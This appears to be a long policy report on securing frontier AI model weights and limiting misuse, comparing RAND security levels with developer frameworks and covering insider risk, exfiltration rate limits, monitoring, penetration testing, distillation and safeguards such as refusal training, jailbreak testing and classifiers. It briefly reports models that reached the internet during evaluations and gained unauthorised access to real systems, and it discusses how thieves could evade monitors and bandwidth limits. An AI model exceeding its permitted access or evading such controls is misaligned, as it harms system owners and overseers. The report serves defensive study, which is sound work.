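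For level 5 there is now a first revision of a written standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. This is progress, but it does not show that anyone has met the requirements. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* makes the most encouraging claim, that developers could already use proven technology to build secure sites for running finished models. These sites would have links that let data pass in only one direction, limited connections to the outside, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but they would be poorly suited to a public chatbot. A developer can apparently have very strong protection now if it gives up much of what makes a model convenient to sell and to work on.

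### How developers match capability to protection

Google DeepMind's framework has followed RAND's scale most closely. Version 3.0, from September 2025, recommended level 2 for its misuse thresholds, which cover weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and level 3 for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that the company recommended level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI. This order makes sense if the company expects states to want the research model and less capable thieves to want the weapons model.

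RAND's level 2 was still a weak choice for weapons because it does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. In April 2026, version 3.1 of the framework replaced it with a "Security Level 2+". According to a GovAI staff member's analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These measures include background checks for staff with sensitive access, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response. The analysis lists no change to the levels for AI research.

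The plus sign makes Google's promise harder to check, because RAND's scale has no such level. The added measures resemble some of those at level 3, but the label does not commit Google to stopping the attackers that level 3 is meant to stop.

The rule for accepting risk has a larger weakness. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows a model that has crossed a threshold to go ahead if its security reaches the recommended level, or if the company judges the existing security adequate for some other reason, such as that it would "match or exceed" what other developers apply to similar models. If every leading company had level 2 security, each could cite the others to justify calling level 2 adequate for a model that automates AI research.

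Until 2026, Anthropic used its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs), whose numbers do not correspond exactly to RAND's. Each level is a set of measures required as models become more dangerous. ASL-3 security was meant to protect weights from most non-state attackers, and Anthropic expected roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on it. ASL-4 security was meant to protect weights from states. The current version of its policy, 3.4, lists Anthropic's own plan alongside more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to meeting alone.

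| What the model can do | Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | Anthropic's own plan, July 2026 | Its recommendation for the industry, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help expert teams make more advanced weapons | ASL-4 expected | At least ASL-3 protections, covering more kinds of use | Roughly RAND level 4 |
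| Dramatically accelerate AI research | At least ASL-4 | Ambitious security research, logging and analysis of all critical AI development | Roughly RAND level 4 |

(The two versions define the second row differently. In 2025 it concerned help to state weapons programmes, and in 2026 it concerns any well-resourced team that wants to make novel weapons.)

The bottom row changed most. In 2025 Anthropic promised that a model able to accelerate research dramatically would have protection against states. In 2026 it said instead that the industry ought to have protection near level 4, and committed itself to funding and completing "moonshot" projects on resisting the best-resourced attackers. An auditor can confirm that the projects took place, but they could finish without making any weights safer. This difference mattered in practice by November 2026, when Anthropic said that it had met the threshold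 for accelerated research.

Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 are harder to place, partly because they set their capability thresholds at different points. Microsoft's framework, as quoted by METR, sorts models into four risk levels. A model is "high" risk if it gives someone with a scientific education meaningful help towards a known weapon, and "critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. Anthropic's first threshold, which covers help to people with an undergraduate science degree, would roughly match Microsoft's "high". G42's biological threshold covers help to a person with only introductory biology experience, which is closer to Microsoft's "critical". Two companies could therefore promise the same protection for their most dangerous tier but apply it to quite different models.

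G42's protection standard, that theft should be "highly unlikely", has the opposite problem to Google's because it doesn't explicitly exclude any attacker. Read literally, it covers a top-priority operation by a leading state, which nobody could promise to defeat when RAND studied the question.

### Which attackers the promise leaves out

Every level of protection leaves out attackers more capable than those it is designed to stop, and a careful framework lists them. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard left out state programmes that specifically target the company and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. The company reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm.

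That is a fair reason to leave out a state with its own weapons scientists, as long as the state keeps the stolen copy to itself. It fails if the copy spreads, whether the state gives it to an ally or someone steals it again. A developer that leaves out an attacker for this reason is also predicting what the attacker will do with the weights, and no test of the model can support that prediction.

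In May 2025, as it prepared to apply ASL-3 for the first time, Anthropic amended the standard's treatment of insiders. The main text of version 2.2 lists "internal employees" among the attackers the standard covers, but a footnote limits this to "basic insider risk", which it defines as risk from people without access to the systems that process model weights. ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders, defined as anyone who has "persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems.

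The definition of "sophisticated" depends only on access, so it could describe a careless engineer with a grudge equally as well as the trained spy the word suggests. The standard therefore covers a receptionist who tries to steal the weights but leaves out a research engineer who can request access to them, although the engineer could steal them much more easily.

In the policy, Anthropic said only that it would put robust controls on basic insider risk and was committed to improving the rest as it prepared for higher security levels. This approach has some merit. A company cannot easily defend against people whose work requires them to handle the weights, and defining who is excluded is better than claiming to cover insiders in general. Many of the necessary controls also have to exist anyway, because ASL-3 still covered criminal gangs, and a gang that takes over an engineer's account looks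 just like the engineer.

The case against leaving out insiders is stronger. RAND put insiders in level 3 with criminal syndicates because robust defence against either takes a similar investment, and its experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant danger. Anthropic's reason for leaving out states does not apply to insiders, because a disloyal employee has no weapons programme and would most likely sell or publish the weights, which might then reach the novices whom ASL-3 is meant to stop. The timing also matters, because when a company narrows a standard shortly before it has to meet it, outsiders cannot tell how much of its compliance comes from better security and how much from the narrower standard.

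Version 3.4 treats insiders much more seriously, but mostly in its recommendations. For models that automate research, Anthropic recommends that even malicious staff with the highest access, up to the chief executive, should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Its own plan includes using AI to search its development logs for worrying behaviour by insiders. This is a way to detect such people, not a commitment to stop them.

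The same version contains a newer exclusion that depends on politics. When setting protection near level 4, Anthropic would consider the strongest plausible attackers that are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Members of such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. If a leading state joined one, the required protection could fall even if neither the model nor the state's ability to steal it had changed. That may be sensible, since a state that trusts the arrangement has less reason to steal. But the policy does not specify who would decide which regimes are credible.

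### When protection has to start

A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights, so a commitment has to specify whether protection begins at the start of training, at the first worrying test result or at release.

Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind requires security before release, and it also makes security a condition for further development. This is stricter than its rule for safeguards against misuse of weapons or cyber capabilities, which are required only at external release. But the full assessment that would reveal a crossed threshold is due only before a new model's first external release. Google also runs lighter checks on versions of a model during development, and it said in a 2025 post that it applies mitigations before models reach the thresholds. How early the development condition takes effect depends on these lighter checks, and under the framework the company largely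 decides how often to run them.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had the clearest rule. Once one model needed ASL-3 security, the company would monitor the abilities of later models during training and pause if they matched the first model's before the security was in place. The rule was looser for the first model to need ASL-3 security. A full assessment was due after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of improved techniques, and Anthropic aimed to finish it within about a month. If it could not rule out the dangerous ability, it would act as though the model had it. A model could therefore have the ability for some weeks while its weights had only the older protection.

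Building the protection takes longer. If level 3 takes six to 12 months, a developer that starts work on the day of a worrying result will have a dangerous, underprotected model for that long, unless it stops using the model or moves it somewhere isolated. An intruder may already have access by then. According to RAND, the most advanced attackers typically go undetected for years, and new protections do little against an intruder who is already inside the system.

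RAND mentions a simple way round this, which is to apply strong protection by default to any potentially risky model until it has been assessed. A drafter could require that protection from the start of training for any model expected to be more capable than the last one, and let the developer relax it after tests show that the model is harmless. The developer would sometimes pay for security it didn't need, but that seems better than protecting a dangerous model too weakly, because a theft can't be undone.

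### Can one company hold off a leading state?

Good evidence supports developers that decline to promise level 5. RAND cites reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for such operations in 2020. The director of the FBI has implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. A state can also cheaply reuse secret software flaws it has already found, so another theft would cost it less than developing an attack from scratch. RAND concluded that reaching level 5 would probably require help from the national security community, and that some of the work could take years.

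This argument applies only to level 5, and RAND did not call level 4 impossible. Level 4 would be expensive and would slow researchers down, but neither problem makes it unachievable. Much of the difficulty at level 5 comes from keeping a model in commercial use. Under RAND's benchmark, weights stay on a fully isolated network except when a model is in production, and RAND sees the main need for new research in protecting models that serve customers. A developer could keep an unreleased model under far stricter conditions than a public one, although its own researchers would find the model much harder to use.

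The argument also does not show that the company should train the model. If nobody can protect a model from theft by a state, the risk of creating it includes that theft. Under the Seoul commitments, a company that cannot keep a risk below its threshold is supposed to refrain from developing or deploying the model.

Critics usually reply that if developers treat protection against states as someone else's job, capabilities will advance faster than security. Events since 2025 partly support this. In early 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise of state-level protection for research-accelerating models, and it reached the capability threshold for such models before the end of that year. Its decision to delay its next model, partly to strengthen security, suggests that it was still concerned about the problem, but its policy no longer required state-level protection.

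Developers can better justify a lower level of protection by pointing to their rivals' security. A thief who wants a capability will take it from whichever company guards it worst, so one firm's level 4 achieves little if a rival keeps an equivalent model at level 2. Google DeepMind makes this point in its framework, and when it first matched levels to thresholds, in February 2025, it described them as the minimum that the whole field should apply. The argument holds only where an equivalent model exists, so it does not justify weaker protection at the leading company. A thief cannot find that company's model anywhere else, and its weights are the ones a state would most want.

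A company also needs to decide how well to protect its algorithmic insights, the research ideas that make training cheaper or models better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for these insights. This might keep a finished model from a criminal gang, which could not train one from the ideas alone, but a state with enough computing power could steal the ideas and build its own. For models that automate AI research, where states are the main concern, level 4 protection for the weights could still leave states the easier option of stealing the ideas. Ideas are also harder to protect than weights because people remember them and talk about them.

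A developer that cannot stop a leading state from stealing its weights can still make commitments that outsiders could hold it to. It could commit to stopping theft by criminal groups and by any of its own staff, and say plainly that it does not expect to stop a top-priority state operation. It could also commit not to train a model that would be catastrophic in a state's hands until an outside team with intelligence experience has judged the protection sufficient. None of the frameworks compared here includes that last commitment.

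## How to put weight protection in place and test it

Once a developer has decided which thieves to stop, it has to install controls, the rules and devices that make theft harder. RAND (2024) named seven priorities: keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems, authorise fewer people to use them, harden the software interfaces that give access to the weights, hire outside testers, build overlapping layers of defence, run a programme against insider threats, and use confidential computing. None was in wide use at the time, although RAND thought companies could achieve all of them within a year.

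The work has a natural order, because a company cannot restrict or monitor a copy that it does not know it has.

### Copies, people and programs

A large model exists in many copies. Training software saves the weights at intervals so that a crash does not waste weeks of computing. Researchers make compressed and specially trained versions, and every data centre that serves customers needs its own copies. There may also be backups, and copies held by cloud companies and outside testers. The developer first needs to list every copy, recording where it is, who is responsible for it, which people and systems can read it, and when to delete it.

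A list of all known copies of the weights lets the developer delete those it does not need, which lowers the risk of theft. Suppose each copy has a 0.5% chance of leaking in a year. The chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 40 copies and about 4% with eight. This calculation assumes that copies leak independently, but one stolen password may open several. The list will also miss any copy made outside the approved systems, so the developer has to keep searching its storage for unlisted files.

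The next step is to reduce the number of people who can reach the remaining copies. Most staff need to use the model but don't need to read its files, so they can send it requests through an internal service, much as customers do. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to give its researchers tools that worked without direct access to the weights. Access also needs to be limited for the programs that train, test and serve the model, because they read the weights through their own accounts, and an intruder who takes over a program gains whatever its account allows.

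RAND recommends granting access to weights by role. This stops an intruder who has stolen an ordinary employee's password, but it doesn't protect the weights from engineers and programs whose roles require access.

### Approval and encryption

For those engineers, a developer can require a second person's approval. Anthropic had its planned approval system running by May 2025, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The second person has to authorise each request when the employee makes it, and the permission then expires automatically. A thief who takes over one account can no longer reach the weights without a second person's approval.

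Two employees who conspire can still get access to the weights, and so can one employee whose colleague approves every request without reading it. A company can measure this carelessness by having testers submit requests with poor reasons and counting how many are approved.

Approval also fails if a thief can alter a program that already has access. Anthropic therefore requires extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, a cryptographic signature on every change, and a named team responsible for each critical part. To avoid slowing its engineers down, it uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. That seems reasonable, although a method that gets a malicious change past Claude once might work every time.

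Encrypting stored weights protects them from someone who steals a disk, finds a backup or gets into badly configured storage. Encryption works best when a separate service holds the keys, so that a thief has to break into two systems. The weights are still exposed when they are decrypted for use. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting them only inside a protected part of the processor that even the machine's administrators cannot read. The hardware must prove which software it is running before the key service releases a key.

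This protects the weights from a dishonest administrator at a cloud company and from an intruder who controls the machine's operating system. It does not protect against faults in the approved software, which has to handle the decrypted weights, or in the processor itself.

### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are very large files, which makes them harder to steal unnoticed. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. A thief inside the network would have to copy the weights slowly, and an unusually heavy flow of data would reveal the theft while there was still time to block it. Anthropic regarded many of its controls as established practice elsewhere, but called these limits experimental.

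If a model has one trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers) and each is stored in one byte, its weights fill one terabyte, or a trillion bytes. Engineers usually quote network speeds in bits, and a byte has eight bits, so a connection of 10 gigabits a second carries 1.25 gigabytes a second.

| Speed of outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte |
| --- | --- |
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
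| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days |

A developer can choose a limit by dividing the size of the weights by the longest time a theft might go unnoticed. If the developer is confident of noticing a theft within 30 days, the limit for this model is about 386 kilobytes a second.

This assumes that the thief takes a full-size copy over one network route in one continuous transfer. A thief who accepted a compressed version a quarter of the size would need only 2.9 days at one megabyte a second. Ten routes with separate limits would carry ten times as much, so the limit has to apply to their total. A network limit also has no effect on someone who carries the weights out on a disk. Because the most capable attackers can stay hidden for years, a developer also needs to cap the total volume of data that leaves the network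 over a long period.

The calculation also ignores the answers that have to leave the data centre to reach customers, which is probably the hardest problem. If one copy of the model serves 1,000 customers at once and writes 50 tokens a second for each, it sends out about 200 kilobytes a second, at roughly four bytes a token. That fits easily under a limit of one megabyte a second. But a company running 1,000 such copies sends out 200 megabytes a second, enough to transfer a terabyte in less than an hour and a half. A single limit for the whole service would therefore be useless. The company needs a low limit on each machine, a stricter one on every connection that does not carry answers, and a way to check that the data sent as answers really is answers.

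Anthropic described its own limits on outbound data as preliminary and did not publish the rate. It expected that copying the weights undetected would eventually become very difficult, even for an attacker who had compromised much of its network. It also thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Setting the limits had already helped by making the company find out what data was leaving its systems.

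A limit on outgoing data also has to be switched on and correctly configured everywhere. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had reached the internet during security evaluations and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration in an outside organisation's test environment. These incidents were not thefts of weights, but a similar unnoticed connection would let a thief bypass the limit.

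### Watching for unusual access

Measures that slow down the theft of model weights help only if someone notices the theft. Anthropic collects its security logs in one place, analyses them automatically, and raises alerts when activity looks abnormal. It also monitors access to the weights specifically.

Thefts are hard to detect because legitimate access is so much more common. If people and programs opened the weights 10,000 times a day and the alarm wrongly flagged 1% of these events, staff would have to examine 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year, to find perhaps one real theft. They would soon stop looking carefully. Cutting unnecessary access therefore reduces false alarms as well as making theft harder. Decoys such as fake weight files also produce few false alarms, because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to open one.

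Monitoring is weakest against an authorised person who copies the weights during a normal task, or an intruder who imitates such a person. It also fails if the intruder can edit the logs, so the developer should keep them on a system that the people being monitored cannot change.

### Suppliers, partners and known leaks

Much of the software and hardware around a model comes from other companies, and a fault in any of it may give an attacker access to the weights. In 2024 RAND estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing weakness in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states would have more than an 80% chance.

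Anthropic buys hardware from a restricted list of suppliers, scans outside software for known faults, and checks signatures to confirm that nobody tampered with a program while it was being built. Its staff computers run only approved programs. The company claims only that this measure and its detection software block "less sophisticated malware". None of these checks would reliably catch a well-hidden fault in a product that a trusted supplier had signed.

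Hosting partners may also hold the weights. Anthropic requires them to have equivalent controls, including approval by several people, separation from other customers' systems, audit logs, protection against insiders and regular attack tests. A developer can require these controls by contract, but it still has to check that they are in place, ideally by including the partner's systems in its own tests.

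Two well-established leaks of weights suggest that partners deserve this attention. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its new language model, LLaMA, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of the company's older models. In both cases the developer had already given the files to outsiders, and as far as anyone has established, nobody broke into its network.

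A less clear case, from April 2026, concerns use of a model rather than its weights. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had offered only to a small group of organisations. The reported access was through a supplier's environment, and Anthropic had detected no breach beyond it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

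Liberal.gr's *Anthropic* relays allegations that Bloomberg published about a private online group. Members allegedly gained access to the model through several methods, including credentials linked to a contractor's employee, and had been using it since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's source said that the group mainly wanted to experiment. Nobody in these accounts alleged that the group had obtained the weights. If the allegations are true, Anthropic could still end the access by closing accounts.

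Three cases are too few to show how common theft is. Undetected thefts go unreported, and a company that discovers a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

### Tests by independent attackers

A developer that checks each control separately can still miss a route to the weights through gaps between the controls. To find such routes, it needs skilled outsiders who try to reach the weights by any lawful means and who don't gain financially from a favourable result.

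The testers should begin from several positions: outside the company with no access, on a stolen laptop, with an engineer's account, and inside a supplier's system. If they start only from outside, they may spend the whole contract on the first barrier and learn nothing about the ones behind it. Their target can be a decoy file, and only a few managers should know when the test happens.

The report should record how far the testers got, which alarms went off and how long the defenders took to respond. Multiplying the response time by the limit on outgoing data gives the most that testers could copy before the defenders responded. If the defenders take four days to notice and the limit is one megabyte a second, the testers could copy about a third of a one-terabyte file. That would probably not make a working model, but a thief might compress the file first, so the margin is smaller than it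 seems.

If testers fail to steal the weights, that is weaker evidence of security than most readers would expect. Testers with a one-in-five chance of success per test would still fail five separate tests in a row about a third of the time. Commercial testers also cannot fully imitate a foreign intelligence service. The developer can partly make up for this by giving them something a state could obtain, such as an administrator's account, and checking whether the remaining layers of protection hold.

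Anthropic uses outside testers, simulated attacks and a bug bounty, and says earlier outside audits produced important suggestions for improving its ASL-3 controls. It did not publish how far any tester got. Its list of further work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so the controls still did not apply fully everywhere when Anthropic activated ASL-3, which few companies admit. An outsider assessing the controls would still need to know how many exceptions there were and whether any led to the weights.

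### What an audit certificate shows

Developers often cite certificates as evidence of good security. By May 2025 Anthropic had these attestations and certifications: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and CSA STAR Level 2. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an independent auditor examines whether the controls a company has described actually operated over a period, usually several months. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that an organisation has a working system for managing information security, with regular risk assessments and a process for correcting faults. ISO 42001 is the equivalent for managing AI, and CSA STAR is for cloud services.

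These four documents show that someone outside the company examined evidence and found that the company largely does what it claims. This is useful because security rules are often written down but not followed. But none of the documents shows which thieves the company could stop. An audit also covers only a defined set of systems, which the company helps choose and which may not include the machines that hold the weights.

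Auditors usually work from samples as well. If one approval in 20 is defective and the auditor checks 25 approvals, there is about a 28% chance that none of the 25 will be defective. A reader should therefore ask for the audit's scope, the period it covered and the exceptions the auditor found.

The ASL-3 standard requires more than certificates. Anthropic had to plan for independent checks of its threat analysis, a sample audit of whether its controls worked, and periodic tests by recognised experts. If Anthropic published even a summary of those results, outsiders would learn more than they could from another certificate.

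### RAND's level 3 controls and what companies disclose

Until recently, an auditor checking a company against RAND's level 3, the level for defending against criminal groups and insiders, had only the short benchmark from 2024. In August 2026 RAND proposed a standardised framework of 262 controls, adapted from SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls for information systems. The controls address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible, and a developer can introduce them gradually over six to 12 months.

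SP 800-53 is a practical choice because many auditors and government suppliers already know the catalogue, and a company can report its progress control by control. But readers could learn little from a score of 261 out of 262 alone, because the missing control might be the one that protects the keys.

The closest published comparison is Anthropic's account of its ASL-3 security.

| | RAND's level 3 proposal, August 2026 | Anthropic's ASL-3 security, May 2025 |
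| --- | --- | --- |
| Controls | 262 | More than 100 new ones, added to its earlier security |
| Ways of attacking | 31 | Six broad groups |
| Main attackers | Organised cybercrime and insiders | Non-state groups, and insiders without access to systems that process weights |
| Source of the controls | SP 800-53 | Several standards, including SP 800-53 |
| Time to introduce | Six to 12 months | Seven months from published plan to activation |

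The numbers of controls are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counted only additions and one company may count as a single control what another divides into five. The seven-month figure also makes Anthropic's work look faster than it was, since many of the measures were already in place when it published the plan. The difference in attackers is more important, because Anthropic's standard excluded attacks by the engineers who can request access to the weights. Anthropic could therefore meet its own standard in full and still fall short of RAND's level 3.

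Anthropic also disclosed that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5–10% it had expected to need. Outsiders can track that figure over time, but it measures effort rather than how well the weights are protected, and a company that bought better tools might need fewer people.

Other developers have published less about how their measures work in practice. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, its forthcoming model, had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that the company responded with isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection and encryption of the weights, and more monitoring. OpenAI also paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, so the controls had a practical effect.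 But without figures or test results, outsiders could not judge how strong the controls were.

In its 2025 framework, Microsoft promises to encrypt weights, restrict access and simulate thefts for models at its "high" risk level. For "critical" models, it expects to need specially hardened workstations and physical limits on bandwidth, and it acknowledges that security practice still has to mature. A few months later, Anthropic began installing preliminary bandwidth limits for a less dangerous class of model. Amazon names its cipher and key service and requires staff to log in with hardware tokens from company-managed devices before they work on model systems. Of these companies, Amazon gives an auditor the most settings to check, and Anthropic explains most fully which attack each measure is meant to stop.

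In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. It attributed the rating to two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times on the record that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3" (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026).

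Anthropic's admission is better evidence than the anonymous rating. In its August risk report, the company acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading developer had reached the required level. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic responded to the Financial Times report by calling for more investment and for cooperation with government, while OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither response, as reported there, gives a date for reaching level 3.

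The rating does not prove that the companies ignored RAND's new list, because a developer that started on the day of publication would need until at least February 2027 to finish. But RAND described level 3 in 2024 and thought then that its priority measures were feasible within a year. Rosen said that going further would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can access, all of which could slow research. The remaining obstacle therefore seems to be at least partly whether companies will accept these restrictions and slower research.

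### Distillation

Even if a developer protects its weights perfectly, others can copy much of the model's ability through distillation. They send the model a large number of questions, collect the answers and train another model to produce similar ones. The new model has different weights and is usually weaker on subjects that the questions did not cover, but it costs a small fraction as much to develop.

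Researchers at Stanford University demonstrated this in 2023 with a model called Alpaca. They spent less than $500 on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and used them to train a small model from Meta. In their preliminary tests, the trained model followed instructions much as the OpenAI model did.

None of the controls on weights prevents this, because the developer sends out the answers on purpose. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would amount to about four gigabytes of text, 1/250 of the terabyte of weights in the earlier example. At the price RAND quoted in 2024, the answers would cost less than $5,000.

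A service can defend against mass collection of its model's outputs by limiting how much each customer can request, checking who its customers are, and monitoring for accounts that behave alike. These measures make collection harder, but a patient customer who spreads requests across many accounts can look like many ordinary users. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By the company's count, that is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account.

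Distillation is less useful for acquiring knowledge that the service refuses to give. If a classifier blocks answers about making pathogens, nobody can train on those answers. But general skill in programming or scientific reasoning transfers much more easily, and the new model runs without the original developer's classifiers. Someone could then train it further on dangerous material from elsewhere.

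A promise to prevent theft of weights should therefore state that it does not cover distillation, and a developer worried about copying needs a separate commitment on the use of its service. The developer could also keep its most capable model for its own staff, so that no customer can collect the model's answers. Someone could still reproduce the model using stolen research ideas, and RAND has listed 44 ways of attacking such ideas, compared with 38 for weights.

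## How to limit what the model will do for users

Even if nobody steals the weights, a novice who wants to make a pathogen can open an account and ask the model for help. Developers limit that help with behavioural safeguards, which are measures that change or restrict what a system does. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, run classifiers on requests and answers, reserve some functions for vetted users, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, and repair the system after someone finds a jailbreak. Each safeguard has a known weakness, so developers normally combine several.

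GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good test of this approach because it was the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI nevertheless offers the model widely, so preventing misuse depends heavily on the safeguards.

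### Removing dangerous material before training

A model is less likely to explain how to culture a pathogen if its training text never covered the subject. Developers can use keyword filters and classifiers to find and delete documents about topics such as weapons development. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes this method and its limits.

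The main drawback of filtering training data is that it also removes harmless documents. Suppose a training set has one billion documents, of which 100,000 are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones but wrongly deletes 1% of the rest. It would remove 95,000 dangerous documents and about ten million harmless ones, and leave 5,000 dangerous ones in the training set. A filter for pathogens makes most of its mistakes on virology and vaccine research, so the model gets worse at the subjects where doctors and biologists most need it.

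Filtering training data also fails in ways that a better filter would not fix. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model can work out what the deleted documents contained by combining general chemistry with an unrelated technique. A user can also paste the missing knowledge into a request. Filtering hardly applies to cybersecurity, because a model that is good at finding mistakes in code will also be good at finding the ones an attacker can use.

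Another drawback is that the developer has to choose what to delete before it knows what the model will be able to do, and correcting a bad choice means training again. Researchers have therefore tried "unlearning", which removes particular knowledge from a finished model. The Forum warns that someone may be able to restore the knowledge with modest effort by training the model further on a small set of examples. In mid-2025 it reported that developers relied more heavily on safeguards applied after training, because they could implement and assess these more reliably.

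### Training the model to refuse

In refusal training, a developer gives the model many requests, rewards safe responses and penalises harmful ones. OpenAI draws its biology examples from real use, invented conversations, and mixtures of the two built around threat scenarios. It also uses adversarial training, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red writes jailbreaks and the model learns to resist them.

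OpenAI tested the result on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, with its classifiers switched off. The table gives the share of attacks that each model refused.

| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks. OpenAI's attackers had written these prompts specifically to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly, and nobody had tuned the prompts to Astra in the same way. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This makes the result more convincing, because Astra could not have passed simply by recognising attacks it was trained on.

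A fixed set also cannot adapt when the model refuses. OpenAI therefore ran a second test with attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns, and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt the attacker was allowed. Astra again did better than its predecessors. The second test is closer to what a determined person would do, so a developer that wants to commit to a number would do better to base it on this kind of test and state how many attempts were allowed.

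The cost of refusal training is that the model turns away people with good reasons to ask. In OpenAI's biology tests, the share of severe requests that Astra handled unsafely was 0.2%, against 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests that it wrongly refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI calls this a slight regression, and in percentage points it is, though a biologist would meet twice as many refusals. (Across all subjects, OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to refuse harmless requests, so the increase seems particular to biology.)

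A refusal rate means little without the rate of wrongful refusals, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on any jailbreak test. OpenAI similarly cautions that some of the better scores of GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, and someone may find a way to reach it. The most serious methods are universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI thinks some probably exist for any model of this kind. Its stated aim is the more modest one of ensuring that finding them requires considerable time and effort, rather than preventing them.

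### Classifiers on requests and answers

If an input gets the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, a classifier may still block the answer. Anthropic has promised to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first generation.

OpenAI screens Astra's conversations in two stages. A fast classifier scans the messages in every conversation and checks only whether the subject is biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model that OpenAI trained for this purpose compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read Astra's internal activity while it writes an answer. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until a separate check clears or blocks the answer.

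Using two stages saves computing. Suppose the fast check takes 1% as much computing as answering the request, the slow check takes 30%, and one conversation in 20 needs the slow check. The average is then 2.5%, compared with 30% for running the slow check on every conversation. But the slow model only checks conversations that the fast one flags, so the pair can't be better than the fast classifier at detecting that a conversation is about pathogens. OpenAI reduces this risk by running several fast classifiers and passing a conversation on if any of them flags it. OpenAI also has to retrain these classifiers for each new model, because they read the model's internal patterns, which differ between models.

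SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological catastrophes, tested the model and its safeguards together. It used BioTIER, a set of biology requests it had divided into those a system should refuse and those it should allow.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused, of the requests it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Refused, of the harmless requests | 1% | 4.7% |

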